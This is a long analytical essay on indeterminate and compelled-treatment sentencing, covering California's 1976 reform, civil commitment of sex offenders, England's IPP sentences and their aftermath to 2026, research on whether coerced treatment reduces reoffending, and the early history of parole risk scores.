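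In 1995 Leandro Andrade took videotapes worth about $150 from two Kmart stores. The prosecutor could have charged him with misdemeanours, but chose two felonies and relied on his earlier house burglaries. He was sentenced to fifty years to life, which the US Supreme Court upheld in *Lockyer v. Andrade* (2003). Nobody had claimed to be curing him, and he had a lawyer and a public trial under a rule published in advance. But his sentence was disproportionate, and a fixed sentence avoids that only if the people who set it care about proportionality.

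### How much the reform caused

California's prisons held about 20,000 people in 1977 and more than 170,000 in 2006. The 1976 law may not explain this growth, because prison populations grew enormously in almost every state, including states such as Texas that kept their parole boards. Thomas Marvell and Carlisle Moody's *Determinate Sentencing and Abolishing Parole* (1996) examined ten states that had replaced parole release with fixed terms, and found a clear link with faster prison growth only in Indiana. In Minnesota and Washington, the change was associated with slower growth.

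The National Research Council's *The Growth of Incarceration in the United States* (2014) attributes roughly half the growth in state imprisonment between 1980 and 2010 to sending more of the people arrested to prison, and half to keeping them there longer. Even if fixed-sentencing laws had caused all the extra time, which they didn't, they would explain only about half of the increase.

Minnesota shows that fixed terms needn't produce what happened in California. Its legislature had a commission set them and told it to take the number of prison places into account. California's legislators faced no such constraint. It seems likely that public fear of crime drove the growth in both kinds of state, and that California's reform removed the officials who might have quietly offset it. In 2003 Brown called the law an "abysmal failure", and as governor again in 2016 he backed a ballot measure that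 widened parole.

Francis Cullen and Karen Gilbert saw the danger early, telling their fellow liberals in *Reaffirming Rehabilitation* (1982) that they had made a bad bargain. They asked why anyone who didn't trust the state to treat prisoners kindly would trust it to punish them fairly. They also argued that rehabilitation is the only purpose of punishment that obliges the state to care about an offender's needs. A warden who wants money for a school can appeal to that purpose, and so can a prisoner who complains that there isn't one, but neither has much of an argument if the only purpose is to punish.

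The evidence for this is mixed. In *Rehabilitation in the Punitive Era* (2011), the sociologist Michelle Phelps found no major change in staffing or participation in American prison programmes during the late 1970s and the 1980s. Academic classes declined only in the 1990s. That is too late for the change in doctrine to have been the direct cause, though the change may have left the classes with fewer defenders when budgets tightened. The older ideal had also restrained very little at Elmira, where Brockway beat men in its name.

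Cullen and Gilbert opposed compulsory therapy and a return to Elmira. They wanted the state to have a duty to offer treatment that prisoners were free to refuse. Their proposal is close to Norval Morris's compromise. It put the obligation on the institution, whereas governments put it on the people detained in the systems that followed.

### Confinement after the sentence ends

A fixed sentence has to end even if the prisoner is still dangerous. Earl Shriner finished a ten-year term in Washington State in 1987. Officials knew he had fantasised about torturing children and tried to have him committed to a mental hospital, but he didn't meet the legal test. Two years later he raped and mutilated a seven-year-old boy. In 1990 Washington passed a law allowing the state to confine "sexually violent predators" after their sentences, and about twenty states eventually had such a law.

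Leroy Hendricks, whose case reached the Supreme Court as *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), had convictions for molesting children dating back to 1955. He was about to leave prison when Kansas applied to commit him. He testified that he couldn't control his urges under stress and that only his death would guarantee that he stopped. A jury found beyond reasonable doubt that he met the criteria for commitment, a far higher standard of proof than Maryland had used for Patuxent.

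Five of the nine justices held that because the commitment was civil, it wasn't a second punishment for the same crime. Kansas had given Hendricks little or no treatment, but the majority thought a state could confine dangerous people whom nobody knew how to treat. In *Sas*, the appeals judges had at least made Maryland defend the civil label by showing that treatment took place. Justice Breyer, dissenting, argued that a state that wanted to cure Hendricks would have started treatment ten years earlier, whereas Kansas waited until his sentence was over to offer it.

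The majority approved confining people only for as long as they were dangerous. In practice, that limit depends on someone checking whether they still are. In *Karsjens v. Jesson* (2015), a federal judge found that Minnesota was holding more than 700 people under its law. In over twenty years, it had provisionally released three and fully discharged nobody. The state didn't regularly assess whether the people it held were still dangerous, so a man who wanted to leave had to go through a slow petition process, often with no recent evidence to support his case. The treatment had stages, as at Patuxent, and rule changes sent some men back to earlier ones.

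Another federal judge ruled on Missouri's programme in the same year, in *Van Orden v. Schafer*. The programme had about 200 people in it, and no one had completed treatment and gone home since 1999. Wisconsin, whose law was about as old as Minnesota's, had fully discharged more than a hundred people. Sexual offenders in Minnesota can't be so much more dangerous than those in Wisconsin, particularly as Minnesota committed more people for its size and so presumably took in some less serious cases.

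Both judges held that the programmes violated the Constitution. A federal appeals court reversed the Minnesota decision in 2017, and the Missouri challenge later failed. Minnesota had granted its first full discharge in 2016, during the litigation.

### Imprisonment for public protection

England and Wales started imposing a new indeterminate sentence, imprisonment for public protection (IPP), in April 2005, nearly thirty years after California had abolished its own indeterminate sentence. David Blunkett, the home secretary responsible, intended IPP for dangerous people whose crimes didn't merit a life sentence. The judge set a minimum term, or "tariff", usually half the ordinary sentence for the offence. When the tariff ended, the prisoner could apply to the Parole Board, which could release him only if it was satisfied that his confinement was no longer necessary to protect the public.

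An IPP sentence did include a term proportionate to the offence, but that term was the minimum a prisoner had to serve, whereas Norval Morris had wanted what an offender deserved to limit how long they could be held.

Imprisonment for Public Protection (IPP) also caught far more people than ministers had expected. According to the Justice Committee's *Imprisonment for Public Protection (IPP) sentences are irredeemably flawed* (2022), a summary of an inquiry by members of Parliament, anyone convicted of one of 96 serious offences could receive an IPP sentence if he had an earlier conviction from a list of 153 offences. Judges then had to assume he was dangerous unless that would be unreasonable. The government had predicted about 900 IPP prisoners, but courts imposed more than 8,700 of the sentences. The number of IPP prisoners who had never been released rose from 24 in June 2005 to 6,078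 in June 2012, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* statistics (2026).

Parliament restored judges' discretion in 2008 and ruled out most tariffs under two years. It abolished the sentence for anyone convicted after 3 December 2012, but left it in force for everyone already serving it.

### The courses nobody could get

In practice, prisoners had to complete courses on subjects such as anger or thinking before acting to persuade the Parole Board to release them. Many prisons didn't run these courses. A man with a nine-month tariff could still be in a local jail with no courses when his first possible release date passed. The Howard League, a penal reform charity, was warning of "a bureaucratic nightmare" as early as 2007.

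How long a prisoner waited for a course didn't depend on how dangerous he was. Suppose 300 men need a course that has 60 places a year. The last man in the queue waits five years, even if he would have been safe to release on the first day. If another 80 men join each year, the queue never clears.

Suppose Daniel's case had arisen in England in 2006, that he had threatened the shopkeeper, which makes the crime a robbery, and that he had an old conviction for assault. The judge thinks the robbery deserves three years and sets a tariff of eighteen months. After eighteen months, Daniel has to prove that he wouldn't seriously hurt anyone if he were free. He can't show this from inside a prison, so he has to rely on documents, nearly all of which the prison service produces. Its staff run the course and write the report on how he did. They also assess his risk, keep the security file and decide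 whether he may move to an open prison, where he could show how he behaves with more freedom.

If they produce nothing, his file is empty and the board can't be satisfied that he is safe, so he stays in prison. If he loses his temper about the delay, a member of staff records it, and the next panel reads that he has trouble with anger. Patuxent's inmates had the same difficulty, but Patuxent at least provided the therapy. In England a man could be willing to do all the work the board wanted and still fail because the state hadn't arranged it.

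Three prisoners took this to court. Jeffrey Lee had a tariff of nine months, David Wells one of twelve months and Brett James one of just under two years. All three passed their tariffs without getting the courses they had been told to take. The government admitted failing in its duty to provide them, but Britain's highest court held in 2009 that the detention was still lawful because the Parole Board hadn't yet found the men safe to release.

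The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in *James, Wells and Lee v. the United Kingdom* (2012). A state that detains a prisoner because of the risk he poses, and relies on rehabilitation to reduce that risk, has to give him a real opportunity to rehabilitate himself. The Court held that the men's detention after their tariffs was arbitrary, and so violated their right to liberty, until officials took steps to get them onto suitable courses. It awarded them modest damages.

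In *R (Kaiyam) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2014), the UK Supreme Court accepted that the state had a duty to give prisoners a reasonable opportunity for rehabilitation, but held that a prisoner denied one was entitled only to compensation, not release. It did not rule that IPP sentences were unlawful in themselves. The limit on the remedy is understandable, because a man who has missed a course through no fault of his own may still be dangerous. But he still bears most of the harm from the state's failure, since he receives a payment and continues to wait in prison.

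The shortage continued after the sentence was abolished. In a House of Lords debate printed in Parallel Parliament's *Imprisonment for Public Protection Scheme* (2022), a speaker complained that long waiting lists added time before a prisoner could "even reach the starting gate for assessment". In October 2024, according to evidence published by UK Parliament, 30% of IPP prisoners weren't in a prison suited to what they needed to progress. Completing a course also didn't prove that a prisoner was less likely to reoffend. In 2017 the prison service dropped its main programme for sexual offenders after an evaluation found that it didn't reduce reoffending.

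### Still inside

On 30 June 2026, 2,271 people on IPP sentences were in prison. The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026) lists 856 who had never been released and 1,415 who had been released and then recalled. By 30 September, the number never released had fallen to 832, by the ministry's count, but the June figure for recalled prisoners is the latest available. Others serving the sentence were in psychiatric hospitals, 233 of them at the end of 2024, according to the ministry's annual report on the sentence.

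About eight in ten of the never-released prisoners who have served their tariffs are at least ten years past them. By September 2025, 233 were at least fifteen years past, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Prison Sentences* (2025). Some of these prisoners did terrible things, but short tariffs suggest that others did not. When the Justice Committee reported in 2022, 608 people were at least ten years past their tariffs, and 188 of them had tariffs of two years or less.

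Recalled IPP prisoners now outnumber those who have never been released. Someone released from an IPP serves the rest of it on licence, under conditions he can be sent back to prison for breaking. According to a minister's reply in Parallel Parliament's *Prisoners* (2026), recall follows when the Probation Service judges that his risk has risen too far and sees behaviour resembling that at the time of the original offence. He needn't have committed a new crime. He then has to satisfy the Parole Board again, with the failed release now in his file. Many recalls do end, and in 2024 the board and ministers released 602 recalled prisoners, the most in any year. But a man who knows that his probation officer can return him to an indefinite sentence has good reason not to tell her that he has started drinking again.

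Campaigners and newspapers counted at least ninety IPP prisoners who had killed themselves in custody by 2025. One prisoner, quoted in the committee's report and again in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Imprisonment for Public Protection*, feared that the sentence would drive him to suicide and wrote, "I have lost all trust and hope in this justice system." Many of these prisoners were mentally ill before they went to prison, so the sentence can't account for every death. But the government no longer disputes the connection. The Law Gazette reported that in September 2026 the justice secretary, Alex Norris, told MPs that some prisoners had taken their own lives with no end to their sentence in sight.

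Despair also makes release harder. A man who no longer believes he will get out may refuse courses, take drugs or harm himself, and a careful parole panel may count all of it as risk, even though after fifteen years the sentence itself has caused some of this behaviour.

Sometimes the original sentence was a mistake. *Flaw in the IPP system* (Rozenberg, 2026) describes the case of Niki Haycock, who received an IPP in April 2006 for offences that the law on IPPs didn't cover. When the Court of Appeal freed him in August 2026, he had spent nearly eighteen years longer in prison than he could have expected under a correct sentence. His case resembles Samuel Daniels's petty larceny case at Patuxent, but on a larger scale. Over two decades many officials must have read Haycock's file to assess whhe was still dangerous, but they had no reason to check whether his sentence was legal as part of that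 assessment.

Others are now having their sentences re-examined. The Justice Gap's *25 IPPs referred to Court of Appeal this year as a result* (2026) reports that the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, had sent 25 cases to the appeal court by late September and was reviewing more than 250. Several involve people sentenced when young, and the judges may have given too little weight to immaturity when predicting how these people would behave.

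### Ending a sentence that Parliament had abolished

In 2022 the Justice Committee proposed that courts resentence everyone still serving an IPP. The government refused in February 2023 and, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, said it had faith in the Parole Board. A new government kept that position. In a Lords exchange in Westminster Brief's *IPP Sentences* (2025), a minister insisted that the board must first find each prisoner safe.

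This argument is serious because the people left in 2026 are those whom the board has declined to release, often several times, after assessing them individually. Resentencing would free some of them on a date set by the old offence, and one of them might kill somebody. But the board's assessments relied on a file that the prison service controlled. Other violent offenders routinely go free when their fixed terms end, without having to prove anything. Ministers were asking IPP prisoners to meet a standard that the law didn't apply to a man who had committed the same crime in 2013 and received an ordinary fixed term.

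Reform moved faster for people already released from prison. Previously, they had to wait ten years after release before asking for their licence to end. The Prison Reform Trust's *Sentencing and the use of custody* describes how the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 cut the wait to three years and created a way for a licence to end without the Parole Board. According to Ellis and Day's *Modest but welcome progress in the long journey for IPP reform*, these changes ended the sentences of 1,742 people on 1 November 2024, about a fifth of everyone who had ever received an IPP. The *Sentencing Act 2026* reduced the wait to two years.

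By contrast, there were 154 first releases from prison in a year, according to a ministerial letter published by UK Parliament in late 2025. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 1,742 had already shown that they could live outside without a recent recall, which no prisoner can show. But the default still matters, because for people on licence the sentence now ended at a set time unless something went wrong, without anyone having to compile a file to justify ending it.

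The Howard League suggested something similar for prisoners in 2025, in a report by a group under the former lord chief justice John Thomas. The Parole Board would set each prisoner a release date, normally within two years, and spell out what he and the state had to do by then to make the release safe, rather than ask whether he had proved himself safe. Officials would have a deadline for arranging a course or hostel place, and the prisoner could see what was left to do. The board could still change the date if the risk became too great, so a few people might wait longer.

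On 30 August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to end IPP sentences during the current Parliament. The announcement, *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), was mainly about keeping other offenders in prison for longer. It called the IPP an injustice but said that a solution fair to prisoners and safe for the public would take time. A few weeks later, Norris promised legislation and said he would consult Blunkett, who had called the sentence the biggest regret of his years in government. Shirley Debono, who campaigns for the families, asked for a timescale and told the Law Gazette that prisoners would stop believing the promise if the process dragged on for months.

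## What outcome studies say about compelled treatment, 1974–2026

Prisoners serving IPP sentences had little hope of release until they finished their courses. That policy rested on the assumptions that the courses reduce reoffending and that they work on people who take them under pressure. These assumptions need different tests. If a prison randomly assigned 100 burglars to an alcohol programme and another 100 to no programme, comparing the two groups' later convictions would test the programme. To test compulsion, the prison would have to order one group to attend and only invite the other. Researchers have tested programmes hundreds of times but have rarely tested compulsion.

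### Martinson's review and his retraction

The most influential survey of treatment research was Robert Martinson's *What Works?* (1974). A New York State committee hired Martinson, a sociologist, and his colleagues in 1966 to find out which treatments it should introduce in the state's prisons. They searched the English-language research from 1945 to 1967 and kept 231 studies that compared treated offenders with untreated ones. State officials saw the results as a threat to their plans and allowed publication only after a lawyer subpoenaed the manuscript for a court case. Ryan (1975) summarised the survey for an adviser to President Ford in *Prison Reform*, a White House memo.

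Martinson concluded that, with "few and isolated exceptions", the treatments had "no appreciable effect on recidivism". One study of young men shows why he distrusted the apparent successes. A programme that combined schooling with training on IBM machines had a recidivism rate of 48% after a year, against 66% for the control group. But the gap existed only between the controls and the men who had completed the training, and it disappeared when Martinson counted everyone who had enrolled. Patuxent's 7% also counted only people who had completed the programme.

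Some of the failures were just as hard to interpret. At the Children's Village in Dobbs Ferry, New York, a vocational programme made no difference to reoffending, but the teachers had opposed it and steered the most troubled boys towards it. Employers then wouldn't hire the boys. Martinson admitted that he couldn't tell whether the training was useless or had never been fairly tested.

Martinson had also grouped very different treatments together. Ted Palmer, a researcher in California, replied in 1975 that 39 of the 82 studies discussed in the article had reported at least partly favourable results. Ryan's memo to the White House fairly summarised the evidence as "instances of success, but no clear pattern". The public version was cruder, and according to the New Zealand Department of Corrections' *Historical Background*, Martinson's name became synonymous with the doctrine that nothing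 works.

In *New Findings, New Views*, Martinson (1979) withdrew his earlier conclusion. After reviewing 555 studies, he wrote that some programmes reduced reoffending while others increased it, depending on the conditions in which staff delivered them. He no longer required studies to have a control group, so his retraction rested on weaker evidence than the original claim. It also attracted much less attention, and California's fixed sentences had already been in force for two years.

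### Risk, need and responsivity

Canadian psychologists thought they could explain why some programmes worked and others didn't. In 1990 Don Andrews, James Bonta and Robert Hoge set out what became the risk-need-responsivity model, which consists of three principles:

1. **Risk:** give the most treatment to the people most likely to reoffend. Intensive treatment of low-risk people wastes money and may harm them, because it takes them away from work and family and puts them in a room with more committed offenders.
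2. **Need:** work on causes of crime that can change, such as drinking or having friends who steal, rather than on general unhappiness.
3. **Responsivity:** teach in a way the person can learn from. This usually means practising skills, and adapting the sessions to his reading level and motivation.

Under the model, the recommended treatment for Daniel, who broke into a shop to get money for alcohol, would be a practical course on drinking, and a longer one if his record suggested he was likely to reoffend. The length would not depend on the $400, so if he has to attend, someone must separately keep the burden in proportion to the crime.

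Hanson (2009) tested the model by combining 23 studies of treatment for sexual offenders. On average, 10.9% of treated offenders and 19.2% of those in comparison groups committed another sexual offence. Programmes that followed more of the model's principles had better results. But most of the studies had weak designs. Few assigned men to treatment at random, so the treated men may have been less likely to reoffend even without treatment.

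Even a sound finding of this kind can lead to more punishment. Klingele warns in *The Promises and Perils of Evidence-Based Corrections* (2015) that officials can use risk scores, monitoring and skills courses to extend their control over people, although reformers promote these tools as ways to reduce imprisonment. If a judge adds a useful course to Daniel's probation conditions, Daniel may learn something from it, but he can also go to prison for missing it.

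### What happened when the small trials came out

Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem of weak designs by including only randomised trials in *Effectiveness of psychological interventions in prison to reduce recidivism*. They found 29, with 9,443 participants in seven countries. The treatments ranged from a single meeting with a victim to a year in a therapeutic community, where prisoners live together in a separate unit and treat one another's addiction under staff supervision. The outcome was reconviction, return to prison or another official record of reoffending.

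Their results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of reoffending with and without treatment. The table converts them into numbers of people, assuming that 50 of every 100 untreated prisoners reoffend. The last column gives the range of results that the data can't rule out at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Trials included | Number of trials | Odds ratio | Reoffenders per 100 treated | Plausible range |
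|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29 | 0.72 | 42 | 36–48 |
| At least 50 people treated | 14 | 0.87 | 47 | 40–53 |
| At least 100 people treated | 9 | 0.90 | 47 | 42–53 |
| Larger trials of cognitive behavioural therapy | 6 | 1.00 | 50 | 41–59 |
| Larger trials of therapeutic communities | 2 | 0.64 | 39 | 32–48 |

Across all the trials, treatment seems to prevent eight people in every hundred from reoffending. Without the small trials, that falls to three, which could easily be chance. Small trials are misleading as a group because researchers tend to publish only those with exciting results. Beaudry and colleagues found statistical signs of this, and judged only two of the 29 trials to be at low risk of bias.

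The figure for cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thinking that leads to trouble, is the most awkward for prison services because they have adopted this approach more widely than any other. Earlier reviews had reported reductions of 20–30%, but they included non-randomised studies and programmes outside prison.

Beaudry and colleagues suggest that treatment might work better if it continued after release. They cite one of the therapeutic community trials, in which 42% of the men who went on to further services returned to custody, compared with 86% of those who didn't. But the men chose whether to continue, so selection probably explains much of this gap. The case for aftercare rests more on common sense, since a prison course doesn't provide housing after release.

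None of the 29 trials described its treatment as mandatory. All the prisoners had officially volunteered, though some may have joined to impress a parole board. The trials therefore test what happens when prisons offer treatment, and even a large benefit wouldn't have shown that prisons should compel it.

### Mandated and voluntary treatment

In *Offender Coercion in Treatment* (2008), Parhar, Wormith and colleagues selected 129 studies from more than 500 and graded each treatment by how much pressure offenders were under to attend. They then looked at reoffending and whether people stayed in treatment. Mandated treatment generally didn't reduce reoffending, especially in prisons, while voluntary treatment reduced it both in prison and outside.

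*Drug Matrix E5 findings*, a guide to research on drug treatment, slightly oversimplifies this by reporting that crime fell more when offenders were freer to choose. Parhar and colleagues found few significant differences when they compared the levels of coercion with each other. They also doubted that anyone in the criminal justice system is a true volunteer.

Selection could produce the pattern even if no treatment worked. For example, a prison might hold 200 prisoners, half of whom want to change. Suppose 30% of that half and 60% of the others will reoffend, whether or not they take a course. If the course is voluntary and the motivated half joins, a comparison with everyone else shows reoffending rates of 30% and 60%. If the prison instead orders everyone on one wing to attend and compares them with another wing, both groups contain the same mixture and reoffend at 45%. The course has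 no effect in either case, but the voluntary comparison makes it appear to halve reoffending. Good studies of voluntary treatment avoid this by comparing volunteers with other volunteers, but not all of the 129 studies were good.

The studies also disagree about what counts as coercion. Farabee, Prendergast and Anglin point out in *The Effectiveness of Coerced Treatment for Drug-Abusing Offenders* that researchers have used the word for a judge who makes treatment a condition of probation, for a prison that sends men to a programme to fill its beds, and for any patient with a criminal case. An average outcome across these situations therefore doesn't show how well treatment works in any one of them.

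In *The effectiveness of compulsory drug treatment*, Dan Werb and colleagues (2016) looked only at compulsory treatment and its effects on drug use and crime. They found nine usable studies, with about 10,700 participants, of programmes that included locked drug detention centres, prison treatment and outpatient groups. Three studies found no difference from the comparison group, two found more crime after compulsory treatment, and two found less crime and drug use. The other two had unclear results and no comparison group. Nine studies of such different programmes can't support a firm conclusion, and counting results this way gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones. The review does show that governments detaining drug users for treatment, as several in Asia did on a large scale, had almost no evidence that it helped.

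### A trial of compulsion itself

OCTET, an English trial that the psychiatrist Tom Burns and colleagues published in 2013, comes closest to randomly assigning people to be ordered into treatment or invited to accept it. It tested community treatment orders, which let a hospital discharge psychiatric patients on conditions and recall them if they need treatment. Supporters expected the orders to keep patients on their medication and out of hospital.

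The trial's 336 patients had psychosis and were about to leave hospital. Researchers randomly assigned each of them to a community treatment order or to an older form of short-term leave. Both groups could use the same services. They differed mainly in how long the initial compulsion lasted, which was a median of 183 days on orders and 8 days on leave. Within a year, 36% of each group had returned to hospital.

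This trial should have detected a large benefit from six months of compulsion, but it could have missed a modest one, because the result is compatible with anything from a 25% fall in readmissions to a 33% rise. Some patients in the leave group were later put on orders, which would have made the groups more alike. Doctors may also have kept patients out of the trial if they felt sure those patients needed an order. Readmission is a debatable measure too, because an order makes it easier to bring someone back to hospital. Still, the people who wanted to restrict patients' liberty had promised fewer admissions, and the trial found no evidence of a reduction.

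### A course that may have made men worse

Mews, Di Bella and Purver (2017) evaluated the Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme for the Ministry of Justice. In the programme, groups of men discussed their offences and practised ways of avoiding new ones. The English prison service dropped it in 2017.

The evaluation compared 2,562 men who took the course with 13,219 convicted sexual offenders who didn't, all released between 2000 and 2012. Nobody had assigned the men at random, so the researchers matched the groups statistically on up to 87 characteristics, including age and criminal record. Over an average of about eight years, 10% of the treated men committed another sexual offence, compared with 8% of the others, a difference equivalent to about fifty of the treated men.

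The matching could have missed sexual interests that didn't appear in the records. If staff sent men to the course because of those interests, the treated group was more dangerous from the start. But the researchers also suggested ways the course could have done harm. Men who hear others describe similar offences may come to see their own as more normal, and they may exchange contacts. Even if the true effect was zero, prisons had used the course for about twenty-five years as evidence that a man was becoming safer.

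### Patients on whom doctors disagree

In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied 16,630 adults under 65 whom doctors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, assessed for involuntary hospitalisation for the first time between 2014 and 2023. A doctor there can hold someone for up to five days if mental illness makes them a danger to themselves or others, and a court can extend the stay. Doctors hospitalised 78% of the people they assessed.

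Doctors try to admit the people in most danger, so comparing those admitted with those sent home wouldn't show the effect of admission. But doctors differed greatly in how readily they admitted people. Those near the lenient end admitted 64% of the people they saw, and those near the strict end admitted 93%. Which doctor a person saw depended mostly on who was free when that person reached the top of the queue, so assignment was close to random among people who arrived at the same hospital at similar times.

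Suppose such a lottery sends similar groups of 1,000 people to each of two doctors. The strict doctor admits 900 and the lenient one 600. Over the next three months, prosecutors charge 48 of the people the strict doctor saw with a violent crime, and 40 of those the lenient doctor saw. In each group, both doctors would have admitted about 600 people and neither would have admitted about 100, so these people should have the same outcomes in both groups. The eight extra charges must therefore come from the 300 people whose treatment depended on which doctor they saw. For those people, hospitalisation raised the chance of being charged by 2.7 percentage points (8 out of 300).

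The calculation requires that the strict doctor would admit everyone the lenient one would, and that the doctor affects later outcomes only through the decision to admit. The second condition is plausible in Allegheny County because other doctors treat patients on the wards. Emanuel and colleagues also checked that strict and lenient doctors saw similar patients.

They estimated that hospitalisation raised the share charged with a violent crime within three months from 3.3% to 5.9%, and the share who died by suicide or overdose from 1.1% to 2.1%. Among 1,000 such people, that means about 26 more charged and 10 more dead. Hospitalisation also reduced people's earnings and led some to use homeless shelters, and it didn't lead to more outpatient care. Earnings fell mainly among people who stayed more than five days. An employer may treat a long unexplained absence as a resignation.

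None of this applies to a man whom every doctor would admit, such as one who has just tried to jump off a bridge and says he will try again. Hospital may well save his life, but the method can't measure this because there are no similar patients who weren't admitted to compare him with.

The borderline group made up about 43% of those assessed, and it may be unusual. In 2012 a mentally ill man opened fire in a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital, and the researchers think this made local doctors more cautious. Forty-six of the 424 doctors admitted everyone they assessed. In a county that admits fewer people, the borderline patients would be more seriously ill and might benefit from admission. The results are therefore a strong reason for Allegheny County to admit somewhat fewer people, but not for anyone to abolish involuntary hospitalisation.

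The same research group cites an apparently contrary finding by Nesbit (2023), that defendants reoffended less when judges required mental health treatment as part of their probation. That treatment usually took place outside hospital, so people could keep their homes and jobs. The two results suggest that the disruption of being locked up may do more damage than being ordered to accept treatment, although neither study measured these effects separately.

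### Drug courts

Drug courts combine treatment with the threat of punishment, and most participants live at home. The first opened in Miami in 1989. If Daniel entered one, he would probably have to plead guilty first. For a year or more he would attend treatment, give urine samples and see the same judge every week or two. After a clean test, the judge might praise him, lead the courtroom in applause or let him come less often. After a failed or missed test, she could order more tests, community service or a few days in jail. The idea is that a small penalty this week influences an addict more than a long sentence he may never receive. If Daniel graduated, the court would drop the charge or reduce his sentence. If he failed, the judge would sentence him for the burglary, and he couldn't contest his guilt because he had already pleaded guilty.

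Mitchell, Wilson and colleagues (2012) reviewed 154 evaluations and found that adult drug courts reduced reoffending by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to about 38%. In one of the few randomised evaluations, Gottfredson and colleagues (2003) followed 235 defendants in Baltimore for two years. Police rearrested 66% of those assigned to the drug court and 81% of those assigned to ordinary courts. This comparison counted everyone assigned to the drug court, including dropouts, so it avoids the error in the IBM study. Gutierrez and Bourgon (2009) graded the wider research on study design and on how closely the treatment followed the risk-need-responsivity model, because the dispute about drug courts had concerned both.

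Drug court studies are some of the best evidence in favour of compelled treatment, but they don't isolate the effect of compulsion. Defendants in drug courts get treatment, frequent tests, a judge's attention and a threat of prison, while those in ordinary courts get ordinary punishment. Any of these differences could explain the benefit. To measure the effect of compulsion, a trial would have to offer one group the same treatment without the threat, and courts have had little reason to run one.

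Average reoffending rates also don't show what happens to people who fail the programme. Sevigny, Fuleihan and Ferdik (2013) combined studies of imprisonment and found that drug courts sent fewer people to prison or jail but didn't significantly reduce the average time served. Long sentences for those who failed appeared to offset the benefit of jailing fewer people. For example, if an ordinary court would jail 60 of 100 defendants for six months each, and a drug court jails only the 30 who fail but for a year each, both impose a total of 360 months.

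The people who fail may also be the ones with the worst addictions. Levin (2026), in *Therapeutic Justice and the Problem of Penal Welfare*, quotes the legal scholar Josh Bowers, who observed that drug courts respond to addicts' lack of self-control partly by threatening them if they don't show self-control. A casual user can stop to avoid prison, but someone who can't stop may receive a longer sentence than if he had refused treatment.

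Levin objects to using criminal courts for this work at all. A judge can order Daniel into treatment, but she can't pay for it, build him a home or create a job for him. When he relapses, she can only jail him or order more supervision. Giving courts more social workers and clinics would help, but it would also enlarge an institution that Levin wants to shrink, and might replace services outside the courts. Levin would rather put the money into a building "without a jail attached to it".

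This is a good argument about where to spend new money, but it is less help to a judge who has Daniel in front of her today when no clinic outside the court has a place for him. Levin accepts that therapeutic approaches may reduce harm in some cases. But if the only available place is through the court, people may have to get arrested to receive treatment, and police and prosecutors may start pursuing minor cases they would once have ignored.

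Between 2018 and 2023, Dancig-Rosenberg and Gal watched hearings in four collaborative courts, which combine help with threats, in Alameda County, California. Two handled drug cases, one served veterans and one served people returning from prison. *Care and Control in Collaborative Courts* describes judges who behaved rather like parents, praising defendants for being open about their feelings and for "emotional growth" while enforcing strict rules with wide discretion. The courts could also influence defendants' jobs, housing and family decisions.

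Many defendants said they were grateful, and Dancig-Rosenberg and Gal think some clearly benefited. Watching hearings can't show whether defendants reoffended less, and their gratitude is hard to interpret because they expressed it to judges who could jail them. Dancig-Rosenberg and Gal propose keeping these courts open, with rules that would preserve the kindness and limit the judges' reach.

The trials did not test whether judges should reward emotional growth. Defendants in Baltimore's court were arrested less often, but nobody has shown that a defendant who describes his feelings well is less likely to steal. Defendants can learn to perform for a judge, as Patuxent's inmates did for their therapists.

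### Testing coercion by a machine

None of these studies compared pressure from a person with pressure from a machine. A related trial, included by Beaudry and colleagues, gave prisoners in ten American prisons a computerised course of 48 interactive lessons and found no significant reduction in reoffending. But the prisoners were volunteers, and the computer only taught them and had no power over their release.

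Drug courts are a closer model for software that tests people often and responds immediately. Whether software could get the same results for less money depends on which part of the drug court program works. If quick, predictable responses reduce drug use, software could provide them, but it might achieve much less if people try harder because a judge they respect remembers their name. The existing evaluations don't show which of these explains the results.

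The harms may not carry over to AI systems either. Hospitalisation in Allegheny County seems to have hurt people partly by taking them away from work and home. A phone alert doesn't do that directly, but an officer might respond to one by locking someone up, so a study would have to track how people responded to the alerts as well as what the software did.

Using one machine everywhere would also make its mistakes harder to find. Emanuel and colleagues could measure the effect of hospitalisation only because 424 doctors disagreed. When they compared people who were admitted with people who weren't, they found no significant difference in deaths or violent charges. If the county had replaced its doctors with a single model that treated similar patients alike, the variation between doctors that revealed the harm would have disappeared. Researchers could still compare people just above the model's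 cut-off with people just below it, but that comparison, too, covers only borderline cases.

The operator of such a system could run a randomised trial instead, and more easily than a hospital can. Suppose an app detects when people on probation have been drinking. It could offer all of them the same treatment but alert the probation officer about only half, chosen at random, and tell only the user in the other cases. Since the software and treatment would be identical, any difference in outcomes would come from the threat of being reported. Many officials would hesitate to assign supervision at random, but OCTET's doctors did so with seriously ill patients because nobody knew which arrangement was better.

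Such a trial would still need a measure of success that doesn't come from the app. Suppose 40 people in each group start drinking heavily again, and officers learn about 30 of them in the group with alerts but only 10 in the other. If the trial counts recorded violations, the threat of prison will appear to triple drinking. Relying only on what users admit could make the threat appear to reduce drinking, because people hide their drinking from someone who can send them back to prison. Blood tests on the same schedule for everyone, with results that never reach the probation officer, would avoid both errors.

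## Risk scores that decide treatment and release, 1928–2026

Parole boards had statistics to guide them long before they had computers. In the 1920s critics accused the Illinois board of freeing dangerous men too easily, and its chairman asked three academics to study its work. One of them, the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, used the files of 3,000 paroled men to compare those who had broken parole with those who hadn't, and published the results in 1928.

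Burgess recorded twenty-one facts about each man, such as his offence, work record, age, neighbourhood and father's nationality. A man scored a point for each fact that placed him in a group with fewer parole violations than average. Among men with sixteen points or more, 1.5% had violated parole, compared with 76% of those with fewer than five. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Burgess tested the points on the same men he had used to work them out. Some of the facts were opinions, such as the item that sorted men into types like hobo, gangster and farm boy.

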